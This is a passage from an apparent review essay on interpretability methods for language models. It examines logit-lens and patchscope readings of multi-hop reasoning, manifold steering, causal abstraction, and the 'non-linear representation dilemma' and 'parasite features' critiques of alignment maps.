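Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, make the strongest case that the curve matters. They shifted the activations of Llama 3.1 (8B) to change its answer, such as from Monday to Thursday, either in a straight line or along a curve through the activations for the days in between. The model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday along the curve but tended to jump along the straight line, where an unrelated word sometimes became more likely than any single day. On a measure of how far the model's outputs strayed from those it gives without intervention, the curve scored 0.34 for days and the straight line 0.93. Across four tasks, the curve did 2.8 times better on average.

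A circle in a plane would give the same result, since the midpoint between two opposite points is the centre, which represents no day. Wurgaft and colleagues also used a linear method to reduce the activations to 64 dimensions before fitting their curves. Their results are good evidence against treating every change of value as a step along one direction, but they don't reveal a variable that lacks a linear subspace. None of the three studies therefore refutes the 2025 statement. This agrees with the argument by Saurez and colleagues that the transformer's linear interfaces favour linear codes, although most methods for finding causal variables search only linear subspaces and so could hardly find anything else.

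It is also unclear whether the curves are continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the circle of days in Llama 3.1 (8B) is a set of seven separate states. Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened at layer 28 of 32, close to the output. Gupta and colleagues instead intervened at layer 2, moving around the circle in equal steps, and found that the model's behaviour hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days.

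Gupta and colleagues then tested what the points between days might represent. Engels and colleagues had reported that the circle respects a continuous notion of time, so that late on Monday might lie part of the way to Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found such shifts, but they were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a step of the same length in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. The points between days didn't represent uncertainty between two days either. In sentences that said something happened "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activations moved towards the centre of the circle, not around it.

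If this is right, it supports using the linear tools, because a probe with one row for each day can describe seven clusters in a plane without reference to a curve. Gupta and colleagues point out that part of the stepwise pattern comes from the model having seven separate words for the days, and that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate a distinct state. Days are also discrete, so colours, which vary continuously, would be a fairer test. Gupta and colleagues leave that test to future work.

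## Whether a missing intermediate value means a direct route

Khandelwal and Pavlick count an answer as direct when they can't detect an intermediate value, as with the director of *Cape Fear*. The model may have gone from the film to 1942 without representing Martin Scorsese, or it may have represented him somewhere in its activations that neither the lens nor their patchscope could detect.

### Values that a reading misses

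The logit lens measures Scorsese only along the unembedding of "Martin". Suppose this unembedding is (1, 0) and a middle layer encodes the director in the second coordinate, giving an activation of (0.2, 5). "Martin" then scores only 0.2, however large the second coordinate is. A later layer can read that coordinate with an ordinary matrix, so the model could still use Scorsese to find his birth year, 1942. A linear probe trained on his other films could also detect him, unless the model encodes him non-linearly.

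Looking for a value's first token makes the problem worse. A model might represent Scorsese as a particular person without raising the score of "Martin", a common first name, or it might raise "Scorsese" instead. In *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) also use the lens with a single token per value, and they acknowledge that this can't handle categories without clear tokens, such as years.

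The intermediate value may also be at a token that nobody examined. Khandelwal and Pavlick avoid this problem by reading every token from the start of the title onwards. Earlier tokens can't contain anything about the title, because each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. But many studies read just one or two tokens. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an invented world like the one in the grokking experiments. In these models, the intermediate entity forms at the token for the first relation, so a researcher who read only the last token could easily miss it.

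A patchscope has a different weakness. It puts a result from the middle of the model where the model expects an input, and the model may not be able to use it as one. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained GPT-2 models from scratch on single facts, such as a leads to b and b leads to c. They then took the activation from which the model outputs b and put it in the place of b in a question about the second fact. The model never reached c, although it could answer both questions separately. Zhang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their standard model, where the activation for an inferred entity at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about zero with the activation at layer 1 for the same entity as an input.

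This problem probably affects ordinary language models less. They learn to copy and restate words during pretraining, and Lin and colleagues argue that this connects the two forms of a word. Still, a patchscope may find nothing simply because the inserted vector was in the wrong form.

### Values that a reading adds

As Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn, a patchscope can also report a value that the vector didn't contain. The risk is high with the version that Biran and colleagues used and *Layer-Order Inversion* adopts. Its second prompt is a list of short descriptions, of Syria and Samsung for example, which the model continues by describing whatever the vector represents. If the vector represents only the song "Imagine", the model may describe it as a song by John Lennon, adding Lennon's name from its own knowledge of the song.

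Vectors from early layers also often contain too little information for the model to describe them sensibly. *Layer-Order Inversion* warns that the model then produces more or less random text, which tends to mention common countries and cities and can match the right entity by chance. To check for this, the paper repeats its analysis with only the tenth of the outputs that most resemble the original question. This should remove much of the random text, but it won't remove the sentence about John Lennon, which closely resembles a question about "Imagine".

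Chance matches matter most when researchers look for the earliest layer at which a value is readable, because one chance match in an early layer is enough to change the result.

### Answers that appear before the intermediate value

If a model works in steps, the intermediate value should be readable before the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* reports that this order can reverse. The paper uses MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops, and keeps those for which the model correctly answers the whole question and each hop on its own. This leaves 609 two-hop, 330 three-hop and 275 four-hop questions for Llama 3 (8B), but only 42 four-hop questions for GPT-J.

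The paper reads the activations with a patchscope at two places, the last token of the subject (such as the name of a book) and the last token of the question. These are the average layers at which the first intermediate entity becomes readable at the subject, and the answer at the end of the question:

| Model | Hops | First intermediate entity | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
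| Llama 3 (8B) | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

The order reverses only in Llama 3's four-hop questions. In three-hop questions, the answer does appear before the *second* intermediate entity in both models, but by just 0.19 layers in GPT-J.

Some of the early readings are doubtful. At the subject token, the answer to a three-hop question is readable at about layer 2.6 in both models, before either intermediate entity. It would be surprising if a model had combined three facts by then. When the paper keeps only the outputs most similar to the question across the whole dataset, the layer for GPT-J rises from 2.55 to 6.28, which suggests that many of the early matches occurred by chance. In Llama 3's four-hop questions, the same filter nearly closes the gap between the answer, at layer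 5.76, and the first intermediate entity, at 5.93. A filter that selects outputs separately for each question leaves a larger gap, with the answer at 5.10 and the entity at 5.88.

The results for individual questions are stronger. Among questions for which both the first intermediate entity and the answer were readable somewhere in Llama 3, the answer was readable first in 37.2% of two-hop questions, 46.0% of three-hop questions and 69.8% of four-hop questions. The claim in the paper's main text that two-hop questions show no inversion is true only of the averages.

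If the readings were pure noise and equally likely to name either entity, the answer would come first at most half the time. Noise of that kind can't explain 69.8%, even allowing for the small sample of 116 questions. But a patchscope will name the answers to four-hop questions by chance more often than the first intermediate entities if more of the answers are common places. One could test this by counting how often the patchscope produces the same answers from vectors taken from unrelated questions.

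### Broad recall instead of hops

*Layer-Order Inversion* explains its results with what it calls a probabilistic recall-and-extract framework. The early layers recall many facts that might be relevant, including facts from later hops, and attention in the deeper layers then selects the answer. Recall gets more specific from layer to layer and also from token to token. By the end of a question about the capital of someone's country, for instance, the words so far may favour certain capitals before the model has identified the country. The paper writes the probability of the answer as a sum over paths π through the model:

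$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid x)\, P(\text{answer} \mid \pi, x).$$

A model can take different paths to an answer, such as working hop by hop or recalling it directly. On this account, earlier studies saw an orderly sequence of hops because the hop-by-hop path is often the most likely, especially when there are only two hops. The paper also finds that when a model gets a question wrong despite having learned every fact in it, later entities are harder to read from the early layers.

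To test whether early recall affects the answer, the paper runs the model once normally and once with random noise added to the subject's embedding. It then inserts one activation from the noisy run into the normal run and measures how far the probability of the right answer falls. A drop from 0.8 to 0.5 is an effect of 0.3. In GPT-J, early-layer activations at the last few tokens had a larger effect than those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, activations at the last tokens had a much weaker effect than those at the subject.

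This doesn't fit well with the readings. In Llama 3, the answer comes before the first intermediate entity on average, but early activations at the end of the question matter little. They matter more in GPT-J, where the answer comes after that entity on average. The two runs also differ only in the noise on the subject, so a large effect shows that information about the subject reaches the last tokens early and is important there. The test doesn't identify that information, which could be the answer, an intermediate entity or the subject itself.

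I therefore think early recall of the answer could plausibly supplement computing in hops, but the evidence that Llama 3 relies on it is weak.

### Direct associations between subject and answer

Lin and colleagues provide the clearest example of a direct route. Their GPT-2 models, trained only on single facts, couldn't combine them. When Lin and colleagues added training examples in which b leads to b, which they call an identity bridge, the models could answer two-hop questions they hadn't been trained on.

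This looks like composition, but the same training also works in a model that can't compute in steps. In this model, every input token has a row of scores for the possible outputs, and the model adds up the rows:

$$\text{scores}(x_1, \ldots, x_s) = \sum_{t=1}^{s} W_{x_t}.$$

With invented numbers, the book example could look like this:

| Input | Boyne | Austen | 1971 | 1775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
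| *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "author" | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| "birth year" | −4 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Title + "author" | 4 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Title + "author" + "birth year" | 0 | −2 | 3 | 2 |

The relations only determine whether the output is an author or a year. The model picks 1971 over 1775 because the title is linked directly to 1971, and Boyne plays no part in that choice. But someone reading the scores token by token would see Boyne first and then 1971, as if the model had worked in steps.

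The training data never pair the title with 1971. Lin and colleagues trace the link between them to gradient descent's tendency to find matrices with a small nuclear norm, and such matrices tend to have rows that share a pattern. Boyne's row needs high values in the columns for both Boyne and 1971, say (1, 1), because the training data include "Boyne leads to Boyne" and his birth year. The title's row only needs a high value for Boyne, so it could be (1, 0). But a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) has a nuclear norm of √5, or about 2.24, while one with two rows of (1, 1) has a nuclear norm of 2. Giving the title the same row as Boyne therefore makes the norm smaller, and it also links the title to 1971. For a simple world with many entities and one relation per hop, Lin and colleagues prove that the model answers every two-hop question correctly with the identity bridge and fails without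 it.

It is less certain that real transformers do the same. As Lin and colleagues increased the number of first-hop relations from one to nine, GPT-2's accuracy fell along with the additive model's, and their scores followed similar patterns. This suggests that GPT-2 may work the same way, but different mechanisms can fail on the same questions. Stronger regularisation, through smaller initial weights or more weight decay, restored much of GPT-2's accuracy and brought the activation for the result of the first hop closer to the activation for b itself. So the route may depend on training as well as on the task.

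Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained language models on single facts, then gave them prompts without the first relation, such as one asking in which city a *novel* was born. The probability of the author's birthplace rose sharply for two-hop questions that the models had learned to answer, but only slightly for questions they still got wrong. Lin and colleagues see this as a direct link from novel to city. But because a novel has no birthplace, a model might well fill in the missing author and then recall where the author was born. The results fit both explanations. The same ambiguity affects Biran and colleagues' filter, which removes questions that a model can answer without the first relation.

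Zhang and colleagues found signs of a direct route early in training, when their model had memorised its two-hop training questions but couldn't answer new ones. They replaced the activation for the intermediate entity with one for the same entity from a different fact. In the book example, this would mean taking the activation for Boyne from a fact about another of his books. At this stage, the replacement usually made the model stop giving the right answer, so the model wasn't yet using the activation as a general representation of the entity. Later in training, the replacement preserved the right answer, and around the same time the model began to answer new questions.

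Most of Zhang and colleagues' results concern a failure that the grokking experiments also showed, in which the model forms the intermediate entity but its upper layers can't look up the second fact from it. They attribute this to training on single facts, which mainly trains those layers to turn a finished answer into an output, an almost linear step.

### Several candidates at once

A model may represent several candidates for the intermediate value. Shalev and colleagues give the example of asking Llama 2 (13B) for the first letter of a banana's colour. The middle layers raise the scores of several colours, such as yellow, brown and green, and the later layers raise the scores of the corresponding letters.

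They tested this idea on 6,547 questions about the countries where celebrities were born, including their capitals and calling codes. For each question they used the logit lens to read the scores of 117 countries in a middle layer. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the model's final scores for all the possible answers:

$$\vec{A}_2 \approx Q_2 \vec{A}_1,$$

where $\vec{A}_1$ contains the scores of the countries, $\vec{A}_2$ those of the answers, and the matrix $Q_2$ is the same for every celebrity. From about two thirds of the way through the models, the regression explained more than half of the variation on average. For the first digit of the calling code in Llama 2 (13B), it explained 86%. A regression fitted to real celebrities even worked to some extent for 100 invented names, where it explained more than 30% on average. The models seem to connect countries with their attributes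 in much the same way whether or not they know the person.

Shalev and colleagues didn't test whether the countries' scores cause those of the answers. A name might raise the scores of "France" and "Paris" independently, and a regression would find the same relationship. They show that the countries' scores in the middle layers predict the final answers better, on average, than the answers' own scores in those layers. But this comparison favours the countries when the answer is a first digit, because there are 117 countries and only nine possible digits. Repeating the regression with the scores of 117 unrelated words would help to check for this advantage.

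If models do work with several candidates, a score based on the rank of the correct one can be misleading. Suppose a model represents several possible directors of *Cape Fear*, and eleven other first names rank above "Martin". The reciprocal rank of "Martin" would be 1/12, or about 0.083, which falls below 0.1, so the model would seem to take a direct route. Looking at the scores of all the directors together would distinguish this case from a direct route.

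### Both routes in one answer

A model can also use both routes for the same question. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It reports that two-step reasoning, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, "coexists alongside" a shortcut.

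To trace the steps, the researchers trained a second network that approximates the model's MLPs with 30 million features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They grouped related features, such as those for Texas, and mapped how the groups influence each other. They then tested the map in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

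This is good evidence that Texas matters to the answer, but it doesn't show that the shortcut contributes nothing. Suppose the path through Texas adds 6 to the score of "Austin" and the shortcut adds 2. After the swap, "Sacramento" gets 6 and "Austin" still gets 2, so the model outputs "Sacramento" even though the shortcut is intact. Measuring the shortcut requires checking how much of the score for "Austin" remains after the swap.

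The case is also a selected example. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captures only a small part of what the model does. The case shows that the two routes can coexist, but not how often they do. If they often coexist, a weak reading of the intermediate value may mean that the compositional route contributes a little, in which case it would be wrong to classify the whole answer as direct.

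### Questions without shortcuts

Another approach is to remove the questions that a model could answer from memory. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) built a set of 7,232 two-hop questions in which the subject and the answer never appear together in about 4.8 billion documents. One type asks for the national anthem of the country where a university is located, another for the winner of a Nobel Prize in the year someone was born. They also excluded questions whose country was easy to guess from the subject's name, and answers that a model still gave without the subject in the question.

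They tested 41 models, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Among questions for which the model knew both facts, the best models did very differently depending on the intermediate value:

| Model | Intermediate value is a country | Intermediate value is a year | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% | 7.6% |

The overall figures are low because years make up about 96% of the dataset. The result for countries comes from at most 166 questions. GPT-4o got 92.8% right when it could write out its reasoning, so it could combine these facts once it had written down the year. On a similar set of questions without the precautions against shortcuts, models scored about three times as high on average.

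The precautions matter for other studies too. Yang and colleagues checked Compositional Celebrities, the dataset that Shalev and colleagues used, against a public collection of training text. For 85.3% of the questions, including all of those about capitals, the celebrity and the answer appear together in at least one document. A model could therefore have learned many of these answers directly, regardless of the countries' scores in its middle layers.

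Yang and colleagues also used a patchscope on Mistral 7B and found countries more often than years as intermediate values. This agrees with the higher accuracy on countries, as one would expect if readable values reflect steps the model actually takes. But a patchscope also tends to name countries by chance, so part of the difference may come from the tool.

All of the training data for OLMo (7B) was available in order, which made it possible to confirm that the subject and answer never occurred in the same training sequence. The model answered 13 of 110 suitable questions correctly at some point in training. For 12 of those 13, it learned the two separate facts first.

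These results rule out a memorised pair as the explanation, but they don't fully rule out a direct route. In the additive model of Lin and colleagues, a title becomes linked to a year that never appears with it in training. If large models also form such links, their weights can contain a shortcut for answering a question even when the training data doesn't.

### Tests that could settle the question

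A simple first step would be to test the tools on a prompt that names Scorsese and asks for his birth year, since the model has to represent him to answer. If the logit lens can't find "Martin" in the middle layers even then, its failure to find him for *Cape Fear* is weak evidence of a direct route.

Researchers could also measure the tools' error rates on small models whose route they already know. The additive model can only use direct links, and a transformer that has grokked two-hop questions works in steps. A tool's miss rate would be the share of examples solved in steps for which it finds no intermediate value, and its false positive rate would be the share of examples solved directly for which it finds one.

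For Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks, the most useful data would come from models whose training text is public. If a model gives the right year only for films that appear alongside the year in that text, it has probably memorised the pairs. If it does just as well for films that never appear with the year, and the director is still missing from the readings, then either the tools failed to detect the director or the model has formed the kind of link that Lin and colleagues describe.

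Researchers could distinguish these two cases without reading activations by changing one of the facts. Suppose they edit a model's weights so that it gives 1950 as Scorsese's birth year. If the model answers the question about *Cape Fear* by first identifying Scorsese and then retrieving his birth year, its answer should also become 1950, whereas a direct link from the film would still lead to 1942. A change to 1950 would be strong evidence for the compositional route, provided the edit had not also changed what the model stores about the film. An unchanged answer would be weaker evidence for a direct route, because a model may store a second copy of the birth year in later layers, as the grokking experiments suggest. The edit may have changed only the copy the model uses when asked about Scorsese by name.

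## Whether interventions can show which values a model uses

Researchers can intervene by editing a stored birth year, but more often they change a model's activations while it processes a prompt. For example, changing the author represented in the activations from John Boyne to Jane Austen should change the birth year from 1971 to 1775. An activation usually holds much more than the information about the author. Researchers can train a tool to isolate that information, but the training may create a connection that the model doesn't make by itself.

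### Swapping activations between two languages

Khandelwal and Pavlick ran a swap of this kind on pairs of tasks that share their first step, such as translating a word's antonym into Spanish and translating it into German. Their data pair "bogus" with the antonym "authentic" and "philosophical" with "practical". Suppose the model does the Spanish task on "bogus" and the German task on "philosophical". They copy one activation from the German run into the Spanish run and measure how the model's predictions change. The words below illustrate the four predictions they tracked, and the numbers are averages over many pairs in the antonym tasks:

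| Word | What it is | Change |
|---|---|---|
| auténtico | the Spanish run's own answer | −0.95 |
| authentisch | the same antonym in German | −0.40 |
| práctico | the other antonym in Spanish | +0.20 |
| praktisch | the German run's own answer | +0.24 |

These can't be changes in probability, because the two falls add up to 1.35 and the probabilities of two different words can't add up to more than 1. Reciprocal rank, which Khandelwal and Pavlick use elsewhere, would fit. If so, the right answer falls from first place to an average reciprocal rank of at most 0.05, equivalent to 20th place or lower. The reciprocal rank of "práctico" rises by only about 0.2, equivalent to fifth place, so it usually doesn't become the model's answer.

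Only the rise of "práctico" is evidence for the intermediate value. "Auténtico" would fall after almost any disruption to the run, and "praktisch" could rise because the copied activation already contains the German answer. But "práctico" is not the answer in either run, so to favour it the model has to combine something about "practical" from the German run with the Spanish examples in the other prompt.

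The copied activation could still be carrying "philosophical", if the remaining layers work out the antonym again, or "praktisch", if they translate that word into Spanish. Khandelwal and Pavlick copy the activation from the place where an intermediate value is easiest to read and insert it at layer 18 of 28, so "practical" seems the most likely explanation. Copying an activation in which "philosophical" is readable but "practical" isn't would help test this.

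The effects were smaller in the two company tasks, which go from a product to its maker and then to the maker's headquarters or chief executive. They were larger in examples where the logit lens had detected the company than where it hadn't, which supports the idea that the lens can distinguish the two routes. However, Khandelwal and Pavlick chose the layer and token position for the swap because readable intermediate values tend to peak there. If a model represented the company somewhere else, that swap might also have little effect.

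The arithmetic result is ambiguous. One task adds 10 and doubles, and the other adds 100 and doubles. They share only the doubling, so the value that the two runs could exchange is 2x. For 699, 2x is 1398, and the run that adds 100 should turn this into 1398 + 200 = 1598. Instead, the main rise was in the other run's own answer, which is 1418 in this example. Khandelwal and Pavlick acknowledge that the copied activation may simply have contained that answer.

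The test can't cover *Cape Fear*, because no other task in the set begins by finding a film's director. The evidence that the model takes the direct route in that case still comes from the readings.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Swapping a whole activation carries over everything in it. Causal abstraction offers a more precise standard. Researchers first write down an algorithm, then look for the part of the activations that behaves like one of its variables.

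Take the usual method for adding two-digit numbers, which adds the ones, adds the tens, and carries a one if the ones come to more than 9. There is a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29. An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on the first sum, the base, but takes the carry from the second, the source. Without its carry, 27 + 64 gives 81. A network implements the algorithm, on this account, if the same swap in some part of its activations always has the same result:

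$$y_{\text{network}}^{\,s \to b} = y_{\text{algorithm}}^{\,s \to b} \quad \text{for every base } b \text{ and source } s.$$

The right part of the activations need not be a neuron. Suppose a layer stores the sum of the tens digits, T, and the carry, c, as the two numbers (T − c, T + c), and later layers take the tens digit of the answer from the second number. The activation is (7, 9) for 27 + 64 and (2, 2) for 18 + 11. Swapping the first number gives (2, 9), and the answer stays 91. Swapping the second gives (7, 2), and the answer becomes 21. Neither neuron holds the carry, but half the difference between them does. An alignment map φ rewrites the activation as the average and half the difference, so that one can swap the carry alone:

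$$(7, 9) \xrightarrow{\ \phi\ } (8, 1) \xrightarrow{\ \text{swap}\ } (8, 0) \xrightarrow{\ \phi^{-1}\ } (8, 8).$$

The tens digit is now 8 and the answer is 81, as the algorithm predicts.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. Suppose the base is still 27 + 64 and there are four sources, two without a carry (18 + 11 and 20 + 30) and two with one (35 + 47 and 46 + 38). The algorithm gives 81, 81, 91 and 91. Swaps through φ give the same answers, so the accuracy is 100%. Swapping the first neuron always gives 91 because the later layers ignore that neuron. That answer is right for half the sources, so an accuracy of 50% here is no evidence that the later layers use the swapped value.

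In a real network, nobody knows the right map in advance. Distributed alignment search, a method that Atticus Geiger and others developed, finds one by training. It starts from a random map, carries out many swaps, and adjusts the map to make the algorithm's answers more probable:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \log p\left(\text{the algorithm's answer} \mid \text{base, swap through } \phi\right).$$

Researchers keep the network's own weights fixed, then measure accuracy on new pairs of inputs. They usually allow only rotations, which assumes that one or more directions encode only that variable.

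This tests more than a linear probe does, because the network has to produce the right output after the swap. But the alignment map φ is also trained, so it may learn to connect a value to an output when the model doesn't, just as a probe may compute a value that the model doesn't.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without restrictions on the map, an alignment always exists. Any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves the task, under these assumptions:

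- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to stand for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on every input having its own activation. An unrestricted map can therefore work like a lookup table, matching each pair of base and source inputs to an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm would give after the swap. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. If a model correctly turns 699 into 1418, interventions using one such map would confirm that it adds 10 and then doubles, while interventions using another would confirm that it doubles and then adds 20.

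A proof that a map exists doesn't show that training will find it, so the paper also includes experiments. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of vectors and decides whether the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the two comparisons were much harder to manipulate in the third layer than in earlier layers, which seems to show where the network makes them. With flexible nonlinear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. The most flexible maps also reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

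The language model experiments used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tried to align this algorithm with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. With a nonlinear map, they reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights. They could also align the two smallest trained models, though less accurately, even though those models never learned the task. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

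Linear maps distinguished trained from untrained models much better than nonlinear maps did. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed that model's own performance and came close to 100% only at the end of training, while a nonlinear map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout. But even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may also have learned a little of the task.

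The dilemma in the title is about which maps to allow. If researchers allow any map, the search always succeeds, so success is uninformative. If they allow only linear maps, success is informative, but only if the model stores the variable linearly, which is part of what they wanted to find out. A linear search could miss a variable that the model encodes nonlinearly, though not the circular codes for numbers. Sutter and colleagues have no general solution. They recommend deciding case by case and admit that they can't formally justify their inclination to trust the linear result.

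Philosophers met the same difficulty well before anyone applied it to neural networks. An early account of computation held that a physical system implements an algorithm if some mapping takes the system's states to the algorithm's states. Critics replied that one can find such a mapping for almost any system, which makes the account trivial. Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction as a stricter account, because the mapping must also preserve the effects of interventions. If L is the network, H the algorithm and i an intervention on the network, they require

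$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Changing the network and then translating the resulting state must give the same result as translating the change and running the algorithm with it. The network and the algorithm must therefore match under changes that never occur in an ordinary run.

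They work through a small network by hand to show how simple such a mapping can be. The network again compares two equalities, but with four binary inputs. One neuron computes $x_1 - x_2$ and another computes $x_2 - x_1$, each replacing negative results with 0. The two neurons have equal values exactly when $x_1 = x_2$, so together they represent the variable "the first two inputs are equal". This mapping required no training, and readers can check it without running a search.

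However, the formal condition doesn't determine which mappings are acceptable, and Geiger and colleagues recognise that lax rules would allow too many claims about what a network represents. They suggest studying these questions in connection with generalisation and prediction. An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this. A nonlinear map had low accuracy when they tested it on sentences whose names didn't appear in its training data. The map had evidently learned how to handle particular names, whereas a variable that records only the order of the names should work for any of them.

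### Directions that the model does not connect

Restricting the search to linear maps avoids the general theorem, but linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2024 exchange about this. Makelov and colleagues had described an "interpretability illusion" that combines two directions. Inputs differ along the first, which has no effect on later layers. The second would change the output, but ordinary inputs don't vary along it.

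For example, suppose two kinds of input produce the activations (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and later layers use only the second number. Swapping either number alone between the activations doesn't change the output. But swapping the component along the diagonal between the two axes turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The second number is no longer 0, so the output changes, and a researcher might conclude that the model uses the difference between the two kinds of input. Makelov and colleagues considered such a result unfaithful because it depends on a direction that has no effect on the rest of the model.

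Wu and colleagues replied that a correct intervention may also involve such a direction. An earlier layer can write a value along a direction that later layers read only in part, as in the addition example above. Swapping the carry there changes the first number from 7 to 8, even though later layers ignore that number. This change is correct because the network itself would produce (8, 8) for a sum whose tens digits add up to 8 with no carry. By contrast, no input produces (0, 1) in the other example. Geiger is an author of both papers, so the disagreement was partly among people who work on the same method.

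The 2026 paper describes a wider class of illusions, in which ordinary inputs may vary along both directions and the model may use both for something. For a linear map that swaps one variable, the new activation is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + \langle r,\, h_s - h_b \rangle\, w,$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations for the base and the source. The direction r measures how far the two differ, and the swap moves the base along w. In a rotation, r and w are the same direction. Other linear maps can read along one direction and write along another.

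Suppose the first number encodes whether a sentence's subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (1), and the second whether the verb should be singular (−1) or plural (1). "The man" is then (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1). With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), a swap from "the woman" into "the man" gives

$$(-1, -1) + 2 \times (1, 1) = (1, 1),$$

and the model continues with "are". A swap between two masculine subjects changes nothing. The results therefore match an algorithm in which feminine subjects take plural verbs, although the model would normally continue both sentences with "is". Sutter and colleagues call the supposed variable a parasite feature. The new activation, (1, 1), is also the one that "the women" would produce, so checking whether a swap leads to an unnatural state wouldn't expose it.

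They prove that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates two groups of inputs, another steers the output, and the groups are far enough apart and compact enough. The model doesn't have to connect the two directions. They also prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. A rotation can't amplify the difference between the groups, so this difference has to be large compared with how much activations vary along the steering direction.

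Sutter and colleagues then trained such a map on Pythia-1b to make the subject's gender control the number of the verb. The map, a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates, had a strong effect on held-out sentences. Rotations alone were less consistent. In GPT-2 Medium, however, rotations worked about as well as the more flexible maps, and in the best layers both raised the odds of the intended verb form about twelvefold. Limiting the search to rotations may therefore not be enough, though the researchers leave open why GPT-2 Medium differs.

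Testing these maps on new inputs doesn't reveal the problem either. In another experiment, on Llama 3.1 (8B), the researchers used sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and trained a map to make the topic, food or entertainment, control whether the model called the sentiment positive or negative. On sentences with nouns and adjectives that weren't in the map's training data, swapping the topic made the intended label 37 times more likely relative to the other. The model represents both topic and sentiment in a general way, and only the link between them is artificial.

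Unlike those algorithms, which nobody would seriously propose, the carry in two-digit addition is a plausible variable. It came from an interpretability benchmark. Rotations had failed to find it in Llama 3.1 (8B), but the more flexible map found it at layer 20. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two directions that the map used, accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of directions left accuracy at 99.12% ± 0.13 on average, so the two directions may matter slightly, but the model can clearly still add accurately without them.

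Removing the carry only slightly reduces the model's performance, but this doesn't prove that the model doesn't normally use what was removed. As with amnesic probing, the model might use another copy of the carry instead, and Sutter and colleagues point out that language models can compensate for missing parts.

Their other evidence is more damaging to the original claim. Using the same carry signal, they trained maps to change the answer by 1, 2, and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. If the change is 3, a swap that removes the carry from 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 88. Every version was at least 96.6% accurate. Since a carry is never worth 3, high accuracy is no reason to believe that the model uses this signal to add 10. The model may still have a carry variable, and Sutter and colleagues allow that it could be encoded nonlinearly.

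They also propose diagnosing parasites by comparing the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that steers the output. They placed prompts at many points in the map's two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. For gender and for the carry, the two groups of real prompts lay apart along one diagonal, but the output changed only with movement along the other, perpendicular diagonal. The natural difference between the groups therefore had no effect on the output.

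The comparison case was ordinary agreement in Pythia-1b, where a plural subject does call for a plural verb. Prompts with singular subjects lay in the region that leads to singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lay in the region that leads to plural verbs. One direction could both separate the inputs and steer the output, as expected if the model uses the subject's number.

The position of the real prompts seems more informative than the angle. Stretching the coordinates changes angles without changing anything the model computes, and Sutter and colleagues note that the two directions of a parasite need not be at right angles. Their definition also requires the directions to be causally independent, a condition they explain only informally. It is easy to accept that gender and verb number are independent, but a carry is related to the tens digit, so calling the carry feature a parasite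 depends more on the geometry and the removal test.

### Combining the tests

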